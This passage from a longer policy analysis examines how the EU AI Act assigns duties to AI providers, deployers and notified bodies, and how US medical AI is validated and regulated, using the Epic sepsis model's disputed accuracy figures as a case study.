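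To validate the model, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand, so that it cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the results. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare that level in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum figure, so the provider decides what share of bleeds the scan reader may miss, much as the SMIRK team set its own limits for missed pedestrians.

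Unlike EASA's draft, the AI Act permits systems that keep learning in service, provided that the developer guards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later training data. For example, if the hiring tool learns from the employer's past choices, and the employer mostly interviews people the tool ranks highly, the new data will keep confirming the tool's rankings.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls its work. These procedures must cover design, testing, data, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. They must also include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, whereas most rules on accountability assign responsibility only to the company as a whole.

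For operational monitoring, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The provider must follow a plan that forms part of the technical documentation, so the plan has to exist before the first sale. The Omnibus dropped the planned binding template for these plans. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start, to publish guidance with a voluntary template. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

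### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To make this oversight possible, the provider must design the system so that people can override or stop it, and must help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the emergency department, somebody must be able to see a patient whom the scan reader has placed last. A doctor who has the authority to do this but not the time would lack the support that the Act requires.

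The deployer is responsible for input data only as far as it controls that data. A hospital decides which patients to scan and how to set the scanner. An employer writes the job description and decides which applications to enter into the tool. Each must ensure that its inputs are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but neither is responsible for the training data.

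The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to believe that the system endangers people even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national *market surveillance authority*, which enforces product rules after sale. The deployer must report a serious incident immediately to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and to the authorities. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

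However, the monitoring duty has a weakness in that the deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the instructions do not tell the hospital to compare the scan reader's results with the final diagnoses, the hospital could plausibly satisfy its duty without discovering that the software has started to miss more bleeds. The provider could not discover this alone either, because the diagnoses are in the hospital's records. The same split hampers drift monitoring in aviation, though the Act at least gives both parties a written duty to monitor.

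The employer must also tell applicants that it is using the system, and must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them at work. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, but an ordinary private employer does not have to.

### How a deployer or product maker becomes the provider

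Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to another organisation in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last situation is the easiest to enter without noticing. Suppose a personnel department starts ranking applicants with a general-purpose chatbot that its developer did not sell for that purpose. The employer has created a high-risk hiring system and, on the wording of Article 25, has become its provider, with all the duties on data, testing and documentation.

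The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that system but must still help its successor. The Omnibus made this duty more specific. The original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. It does not have to do any of this if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer could therefore avoid the duty by including such a sentence in its terms of use.

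That exception is partly reasonable, because without it a developer could have to support thousands of uses it had advised against. But the sentence doesn't stop anyone from using the chatbot to rank applicants, and it leaves the employer with duties for which the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

A manufacturer that sells an AI safety component with its product and under its own name counts as the provider, even if another firm trained the model. This matches the FAA's approach of holding the designer responsible for the whole system. The AI Act goes further by requiring the supplier and the provider to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Since the Omnibus, authorities can fine either of them for failing to do so.

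### Who checks the provider's work

The provider of the hiring tool assesses its own compliance through a procedure called *internal control*, which applies to every Annex III use except biometrics. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking that shows compliance with EU rules, and registers the system in an EU database. No outside organisation has to see the evidence before employers start using the tool, but a national authority can demand it later.

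A recital in the original Act (part of the preamble that explains a law's aims) justified limiting outside assessment in an initial phase on the grounds that existing certifiers had experience in product safety and not in risks such as discrimination. That is a fair description of their experience, but the limit means that applicants depend on the provider's honesty and on authorities that act mostly afterwards.

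The provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people from a distance, can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied the Commission's common specifications or *harmonised standards*, which are technical standards written at the Commission's request that give a presumption of compliance. Otherwise, it generally has to use a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Annex 7*, the provider may choose which notified body to use but must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another one.

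If a biometric system runs on a general-purpose model from the same company, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the system and takes charge of any outside assessment. The Commission must give the assessment to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider still pays them directly.

The scan reader follows the most demanding route. If a wrong result could lead to death or irreversible harm, the Medical Devices Regulation places the software in class III, its highest risk class. The manufacturer prepares one set of technical documentation for both this regulation and the AI Act, and can run one quality management system for both. It then applies to a notified body for medical devices. Once the new designation system is in place, that body will need one code for AI in medical devices and another for the kind of technology, here AI that processes images.

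The notified body assesses the quality management system, including the procedures for data and for monitoring after sale, and examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, but only as far as its task requires. It can ask for more evidence or tests. If the manufacturer's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out suitable tests itself. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the manufacturer has to retrain the model before applying again.

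After approval, the notified body continues to audit the quality management system and can run further tests. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The manufacturer can therefore agree in advance how a model may change. The FAA had no method for doing this in 2024.

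### Whether notified bodies should test datasets

The original Act required notified bodies to check the data and documentation of AI in regulated products, but left any assessment of the quality management system to the product's own law. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act, would have changed the procedure for the scan reader. It added an assessment of the quality management system and deleted the references to the checks on data and technical documentation.

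BSI (2026), a certification company that includes a notified body in the Netherlands, objected that notified bodies would "no longer be allowed" to review or test datasets, so biases, gaps and inappropriate uses of data might go undetected. BSI had a commercial interest in keeping these assessments because it sells them. It may also have overstated the effect, because removing a duty to check datasets does not necessarily forbid checking them. However, others who do not sell these assessments raised the same objection.

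Four employees of Germany's national accreditation body, writing in a personal capacity, reached a similar conclusion in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). Their concern was narrower than BSI's. Some product laws let a notified body assess only the manufacturer's quality assurance, without testing or inspecting the product. For those products, the proposal would have allowed an AI system onto the market without anyone outside the company examining it. The original Act had the opposite fault, since a notified body could sometimes examine the system without examining the organisation behind it. Jacobs and colleagues argued that both checks were necessary.

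In the final law, as published by the European Union, the amended Article 43 keeps the checks on data and technical documentation and adds requirements for assessment and continuing surveillance of the quality management system.

| Version | Data and technical documentation | Quality management system |
|---|---|---|
| Act of 2024 | Notified body checks them | Notified body assesses it only if the product's own law requires this |
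| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | No separate check under the AI Act | Notified body assesses it |
| Final law, July 2026 | Notified body checks them | Notified body assesses it and keeps it under surveillance |

There was a case for the Commission's version, because notified bodies already review clinical evidence for medical devices, and a second review of the data takes time and exposes patients' records to more people. But clinical results show how a device performed on the patients in a study. They may not show which patients were missing from the training data, which an emergency department in another country would want to know.

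Notified bodies cannot fully answer that question with the manufacturer's data either. If neither the training data nor the test data include children, retesting on the same data will not show how the scan reader handles children. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, therefore also calls for access to independent, well-documented datasets where extra testing needs them. The Act entitles notified bodies to see the manufacturer's data but does not provide them with data of their own.

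Privacy rules may also hinder checks by notified bodies. The Act lets a provider use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias when no other data will do, but only if no other party gets access to it. It is unclear how a notified body with "full access" to the datasets could check that work. This restriction covers only data processed under the exception, not ordinary medical records.

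The Omnibus also allows later exemptions. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit particular duties because the law governing a product already gives equal or better protection. The duties it may limit include those on data, accuracy, quality management and suppliers. They do not include the rule that notified bodies check datasets, but that check would achieve less for a product if the Commission had reduced the duty on data.

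### What borrowed product procedures can miss

Jacobs and colleagues also criticise the Act more broadly for borrowing procedures from older laws on lifts, toys, boats and medical devices, most of which date from before anyone expected such products to contain learned models. In one common procedure, a notified body examines the product's design and the manufacturer declares that later units match it. That works for a toy, because a second toy made to the same design will behave like the first. It is less informative about a model whose performance may decline as its surroundings change, or whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. It then matters how the company notices and responds to problems, which an inspection of one version cannot show.

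Their paper appeared just after the Omnibus was adopted but discusses the proposal. The final law resolves much of this criticism for regulated products, since notified bodies that carry out these assessments must now examine the company's quality management system and keep monitoring it. Nothing changes for the hiring tool, because internal control requires the provider to assess its own system only once, with no equivalent of a notified body's surveillance. A hiring tool can become more biased over time, just as a scan reader can lose accuracy, but only the scan reader will have an outside body checking whether the monitoring works.

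The other problem is which products count as high-risk. Under the Act, AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the law governing that product requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the Medical Devices Regulation waives that assessment for most devices custom-made for a particular patient, even those in its highest risk class. AI in these devices is therefore exempt from all the high-risk duties, including those on data and human oversight, and the Omnibus did not change this. Few software products are custom-made devices today, but Jacobs and colleagues think personalised medicine could make the gap more important.

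Jacobs and colleagues also examine products, such as some boats, whose manufacturers can avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Read literally, the Act seems to exclude these products from the high-risk class, since the laws covering them do not strictly require an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argue for including them, because otherwise a paragraph of Article 43 about such products would have no purpose. The Omnibus supports their reading. Under it, the duties apply to these products, but manufacturers can still assess themselves only if they also apply standards that cover the AI requirements.

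Jacobs and colleagues credited the Machinery Regulation with partly solving the problem, because it requires outside assessment of safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. The Omnibus has since moved machinery into the same indirect group as cars and aircraft, so the Commission must now write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Whether there will be enough qualified notified bodies

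BSI doubts that designation under a product law proves competence in AI. When authorities approved a notified body for medical devices, they checked that its staff understood medical devices, but not whether anyone could judge a training set, because no law required it. Jacobs and colleagues found the accreditation standards for bodies that carry out these procedures well suited to the purpose. This is compatible with BSI's doubt, since the standards may require the right skills even if too few people have them.

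The Omnibus temporarily lets existing notified bodies assess AI in the products they cover if authorities have already checked their independence, impartiality, integrity and relevant staff competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. BSI had warned that a fixed deadline could force notified bodies to rush their applications, and asked for a simple extension of their existing designation. The Omnibus partly meets this request by providing for a single application and a unified assessment where the product law allows it.

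BSI also complained that the proposal left unclear what these bodies could do during the 18 months before the deadline. The final text is still unclear. A recital says their temporary power lasts for those 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties for products begin. But the article itself sets only a deadline for applying, with no end date for the power. A manufacturer preparing a scan reader for August 2028 would want to know well before then whether the power will still apply.

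Postponing the duties gives notified bodies more time to hire, but BSI argues that repeated or open-ended delay discourages them from hiring, because certifiers will not invest in staff for work that may never come. BSI wanted fixed dates, and the final law provides them.

### Who pays for the harm

Breaching most of the Act's duties for providers, deployers and notified bodies can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The fines do not go to the patient or the applicant, who has to rely on liability law for compensation.

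In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who claim that someone's fault caused them harm through an AI system. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so. National law therefore still governs negligence claims, and it differs between member states.

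The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect in the scan reader injures a patient, the manufacturer is liable whether or not it was careless. The supplier of a defective component, such as the neural network, can also be liable. A company that substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability, much as it takes on the provider's duties under the AI Act.

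The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. However, courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. A manufacturer that neglected its duties on data could therefore have a much weaker case in court. But Jacobs and colleagues warn that the CE marking is no defence against product liability, and that passing an assessment often does not prove that a system meets every safety requirement.

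The Directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not hospitals that only use the product. A hospital that ignored the instructions or left the scan reader unsupervised would be judged under national negligence law. A later section covers a breast implant case in which courts had to decide whether patients can claim against the notified body.

Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for a lost job opportunity. A rejected job applicant would therefore normally bring a discrimination claim against the employer. Once the applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, EU equality law requires the employer to prove that there was none, so the employer would have to explain rankings from a model that it did not train.

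### Legal duties without the technical evidence

That employer illustrates a general objection to the Act: the party with the legal duty often lacks the evidence needed to fulfil it. The Act uses documentation, logs and agreements with suppliers to get the evidence to that party, but none of the three does so completely.

The full technical documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, while the deployer receives the less detailed instructions for use. These must include the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could make it dangerous or less accurate and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. That is enough for a hospital to decide whether the scan reader suits its patients, but an employer may need more to defend a ranking in court.

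Logs record what happened in use, but the Act specifies their contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely. Other systems must log events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring the system, so the scan reader's log might contain the time and the result but not the image. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, while the minimum for logs is six months. The Act also requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. For medical software that should be much longer than six months, but somebody has to decide how long. The provider and deployer are each required to keep only the logs under their own control. If a cloud company stores the logs, the contract needs to specify who can access them.

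Supplier agreements address the problem that the FAA left to the market. The provider of a scan reader can point to a legal duty backed by fines when it asks a large AI company for information. The parties still decide what the agreement contains, within the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and the AI Office's model terms will be voluntary. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Developers of general-purpose models must separately document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them, but this duty does not require them to hand over the training data.

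These arrangements could work reasonably well for the manufacturer of the scan reader. It knows that it is the provider, it chooses its supplier before development, and a notified body will ask for any missing evidence. The personnel department with the chatbot has none of these advantages. It may not realise that it has become a provider, and the developer may owe it no help. Even if it did realise, it could not show that the training data suited the task, so it would have to stop using the chatbot to rank applicants to comply with the law. Because hiring systems go through internal control, nobody outside the company would have to ask for the missing evidence before the company began rejecting applicants.

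## Medical AI: manufacturers, the FDA and hospitals

In Europe, a notified body would have to check the scan reader before a hospital could buy it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices itself, but some widely used medical AI has reached patients without FDA review. The best-documented case is a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills.

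### The Epic sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals use electronic health records software from Epic Systems. Epic supplied a sepsis model with the software, having developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. Every 15 minutes, the model calculated a risk score for each patient and alerted staff if the score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen. According to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the model did not need FDA review, no formal system monitored it across hospitals, and nobody had to report centrally if the model harmed a patient.

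In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as the model's first independent validation. They compared its scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 6.6%.

The main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's own documents gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan team measured 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model flagged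 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It might have helped only 183 patients, those it caught who had not received timely antibiotics from staff.

The two sets of figures differed partly because Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. However, a model built to that definition did not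 do what a hospital needed.

A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model scored lower when the researchers excluded later predictions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, it scored 87% when they counted predictions from the whole stay, 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

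Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Its spokesperson said the Michigan threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while a higher one would suit ordinary wards. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying each health system needs to set its own thresholds, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might have missed. Epic also said customers could see the full formula.

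The point about thresholds addresses the complaint about false alarms but not the one about accuracy. The AUC covers every possible threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised it from 0.63 to 0.76, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. The 183 patients were among 6,971 stays the model flagged, so staff would have had to look into about 38 stays for each patient they might otherwise have missed.

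Epic had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new model used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before clinical use, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Local training improves the model's fit to the hospital's patients, but it gives the hospital part of the developer's work.

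### What later evaluations found

Evaluations of the first version varied widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median lead time of zero minutes. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, covered in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that it did worse where patients were sicker and sepsis was more common. Results were better in a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, where patients got antibiotics sooner when emergency doctors and pharmacists saw the warnings (discussed by Epic's director of nursing informatics in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). A model with modest accuracy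 can still help if somebody has planned who will act on its warnings.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using live data collected just after each had switched to it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, but all four had first tuned it to their own records, so the study cannot show how it performs untuned. It still produced many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

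By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the original, and no outside party had made them switch.

### Why a developer's validation does not settle local performance

A nurse who gets an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This share is the *positive predictive value*. It depends on the model's *sensitivity* (the share of sepsis cases it flags), its *specificity* (the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone) and how common sepsis is in that hospital:

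share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × rate) / [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

In the 2021 study, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and 6.6% of hospital stays involved sepsis. Out of 10,000 stays, 660 would involve sepsis and the model would flag 218 of them. It would also flag 17% of the other 9,340 stays, producing 1,588 false alarms. So 218 of 1,806 alerts would be correct, or 12%, which is the figure the Michigan team reported.

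Suppose a hospital with a sepsis rate of 2.2%, the rate at MetroHealth in the later study, installs the same model and gets the same sensitivity and specificity. In 10,000 stays, it would have 220 sepsis cases. The model would catch 73 of them and raise 1,663 false alarms. Only about one alert in 24 (4%) would be correct, compared with one in eight where sepsis was more common.

This calculation shows why a hospital cannot copy another hospital's results, but it does not reliably predict the hospital's own results, because sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals. Wong and colleagues measured this variation for the second version. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases, and excluded patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a usable score.

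| Health system | Sepsis rate among the patients included | Threshold score | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

With Michigan's specificity and MetroHealth's sepsis rate, the formula predicts that 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would be right, but 20% were. Although MetroHealth had fewer sepsis cases, they were easier to tell apart from its other patients. Wong and colleagues think the model works better on sepsis already present on arrival than on sepsis that develops in hospital, which is more common in the complicated cases that large teaching hospitals treat.

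The same thing can happen inside one hospital group. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Alerts were right 14% of the time in patients over 69 and 23% of the time in those under 34, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. The higher rate alone would make alerts far more reliable for older patients, but specificity was 68% for them, compared with 99% for the younger ones.

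Tuttle and colleagues also showed that the model's measured performance depends heavily on how evaluators count its predictions. Most studies use the highest score from each stay, which gave an AUC of 0.86, with 14.5% of alerts correct. When the team judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to how staff see them, the AUC fell to 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were correct. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce the burden on staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53. A vendor and a hospital could therefore both report honest figures for the same patients and still disagree about whether the model works.

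Performance also changes over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The model may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed, or it may have been correctly flagging more people who were very ill. Only someone with access to patient outcomes could determine which explanation was right.

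### What manufacturers submit and what the FDA reviews

If the FDA had reviewed the sepsis model, Epic would have had to send it evidence first. Most AI devices reach the US market through the *510(k)* route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through *De Novo* review, while the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which generally requires clinical evidence. The manufacturer submits the intended use, a risk analysis, software documentation and test results. The FDA examines these and can ask for more information, but it normally relies on the manufacturer's tests instead of running its own.

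In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance specific to AI. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they collected and labelled their data, whether the data represent the intended patients, how the model performs for different groups, and how they will monitor it after sale. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the draft was still not final in October 2026, though the FDA had made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months. The final version will still be a recommendation, but the FDA can refuse a device if the evidence is inadequate.

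After sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their device. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules are much better suited to an infusion pump that stops working than to a model that gives no warning about a patient who later dies of sepsis. Such a death looks like any other sepsis death unless someone checks whether the model should have flagged the patient.

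The FDA knows this is a weakness. After its advisers discussed the subject in November 2024, it asked the public in 2025 how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. It followed in August 2026 with a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026), which also covers monitoring after sale and drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Neither document creates a duty. Taylor lists only one new draft among the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027, on generative AI, so separate guidance on monitoring seems unlikely before late 2027. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that a senator released draft legislation in October 2026 that would give the FDA new powers over AI.

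### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to avoid this review by including a *predetermined change control plan* in the original submission. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

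The maker of scan-reading software could, for example, plan to retrain its model on images from new brands of scanner. The plan would specify which data the company will use, how it will keep the test images separate, what sensitivity the new version must reach and how it will tell hospitals about the update. If the new version passes, the company can release it without going back to the FDA. If it fails, or if the company wants to use the software for strokes as well as bleeding, the plan does not cover the release.

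These plans can avoid the conflict that the FAA described between quick repairs and thorough assurance. They also change what the certifying organisation checks. The FDA approves the test and the pass mark, but the manufacturer runs the test and decides whether the new version has passed. The FDA can inspect the records later. This arrangement is reasonable if the test data represent the patients in the hospitals that receive the update. A plan can also cover local changes, with different versions for different hospitals. Each hospital then needs to know which version it has and whether its old threshold is still appropriate.

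### Decision-support software that escapes review

Some software never reaches this process because the law doesn't count it as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, set out:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns in continuous measurements.
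- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about a patient's care.
- It explains the basis for a recommendation well enough that the professional does not have to rely primarily on it.

The scan reader fails the first criterion. For much other software, the last two criteria matter most, and the FDA relaxed its reading of them in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device. Under the new version, the FDA will not enforce the device rules against some of this software. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger give the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours,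 it would still need review.

The distinction exists because a doctor has time to question a long-term risk score but may have to act at once on an urgent one. The FDA considers automation and time pressure when it decides whether a professional can review a recommendation independently. By this reasoning a sepsis alert is a device, and CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis and stroke alerts among the functions that the FDA still treats as devices. The FDA authorised a sepsis tool from the company Prenosis through De Novo review in April 2024. Epic's second version uses 66 features of a patient's record and recalculates every 15 minutes, so a nurse with several patients could hardly check its reasoning each time.

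The exemption relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes. But a doctor who can see that a heart score used the right blood pressure may still be unable to see that the model overestimates risk in women. Only a test on many patients would show that, and no regulator has to see one before exempt software goes into use. Gonzalez and Newberger generally welcome lighter rules for low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. The day after relaxing its guidance, the FDA withdrew its document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

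### Recalls and missing clinical evidence

FDA authorisation does not guarantee that anyone has tested a device on patients. In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that they found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%) of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices. Some manufacturers may have submitted unpublished evidence to the FDA, but a hospital choosing between products could not have read it.

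In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues followed 950 AI devices after authorisation and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were more frequent among devices without reported clinical validation.

That pattern is consistent with testing on patients catching faults early, but does not prove that it does. A recall may concern a cable or an ordinary software bug instead of the learned model. Publicly traded companies accounted for most of the recalls, perhaps because they sell more devices and have more staff looking for faults. A device with no recalls may be safe, or it may have few users and nobody checking its output. The early timing of the recalls is harder to dismiss. If so many problems appear in the first year, hospitals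 that buy a new device are doing some of the testing, even if they did not plan to.

### What hospitals do

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed survey answers that 2,425 US hospitals gave to the American Hospital Association in 2023 (*Health Affairs*, January 2025). About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

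These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do, since a hospital could count a brief check of one model as an evaluation. The differences between hospitals may matter more than the averages. Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test locally. Poorer and independent hospitals tested less, even though their patients are quite different from those at the academic centres that publish most validation studies.

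No general federal rule requires a hospital to validate a model before using it. The closest is a 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule, which required hospitals that receive federal money, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule covers some kinds of bias but not accuracy in general.

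In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, issued AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It advises hospitals to ask the vendor how it tested the model and on whom, to check whether the model suits their own patients, and to keep monitoring it after it goes live, with the closest monitoring for tools that most directly affect care. It also advises hospitals to report AI-related incidents confidentially to independent organisations so that others can learn from them.

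The guidance is voluntary, though the two organisations said they would follow it with practical handbooks and a certification programme. Many hospitals rely on Joint Commission accreditation to qualify for payment by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. If the Joint Commission made local validation a condition of accreditation, few hospitals could ignore it. Without such a condition, the hospitals most likely to follow the guidance are those that already have the staff to do the work.

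### Who should validate a model locally

Hospitals are well placed to evaluate models because they have the patients and their eventual diagnoses, choose the alert threshold, and know whether anyone responds to the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, notes that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. A vendor's validation would not have revealed that. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should pay for data scientists to evaluate models, just as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients.

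Small hospitals cannot easily do this because they lack staff and, even with more staff, would have too few patients to measure a model's performance precisely. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 3% would have 60 cases. If the model caught 36 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The hospital couldn't tell a model that catches half of all cases from one that catches 70%. If it checked for bias against a group that accounts for 15 of the cases, the margin would be about 25 points.

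Vendors have the staff, and a company with hundreds of customers could compare results between them. They also control the model. A hospital that discovers a fault can raise the model's threshold or switch it off, but usually cannot repair it. The 2021 editorial predicted that more complex models would make local validation harder, and that developers would then have to publish more about performance or provide code and data on request. Giving vendors this duty would place it on the party that can correct the fault, as the FAA's rule does in aviation.

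The objection is that the vendor would be evaluating its own product, as Epic did using its own definition of sepsis. A vendor could reasonably prefer the method that gave 0.86 in Boston to the one that gave 0.62, and its customers might never learn that there was a choice.

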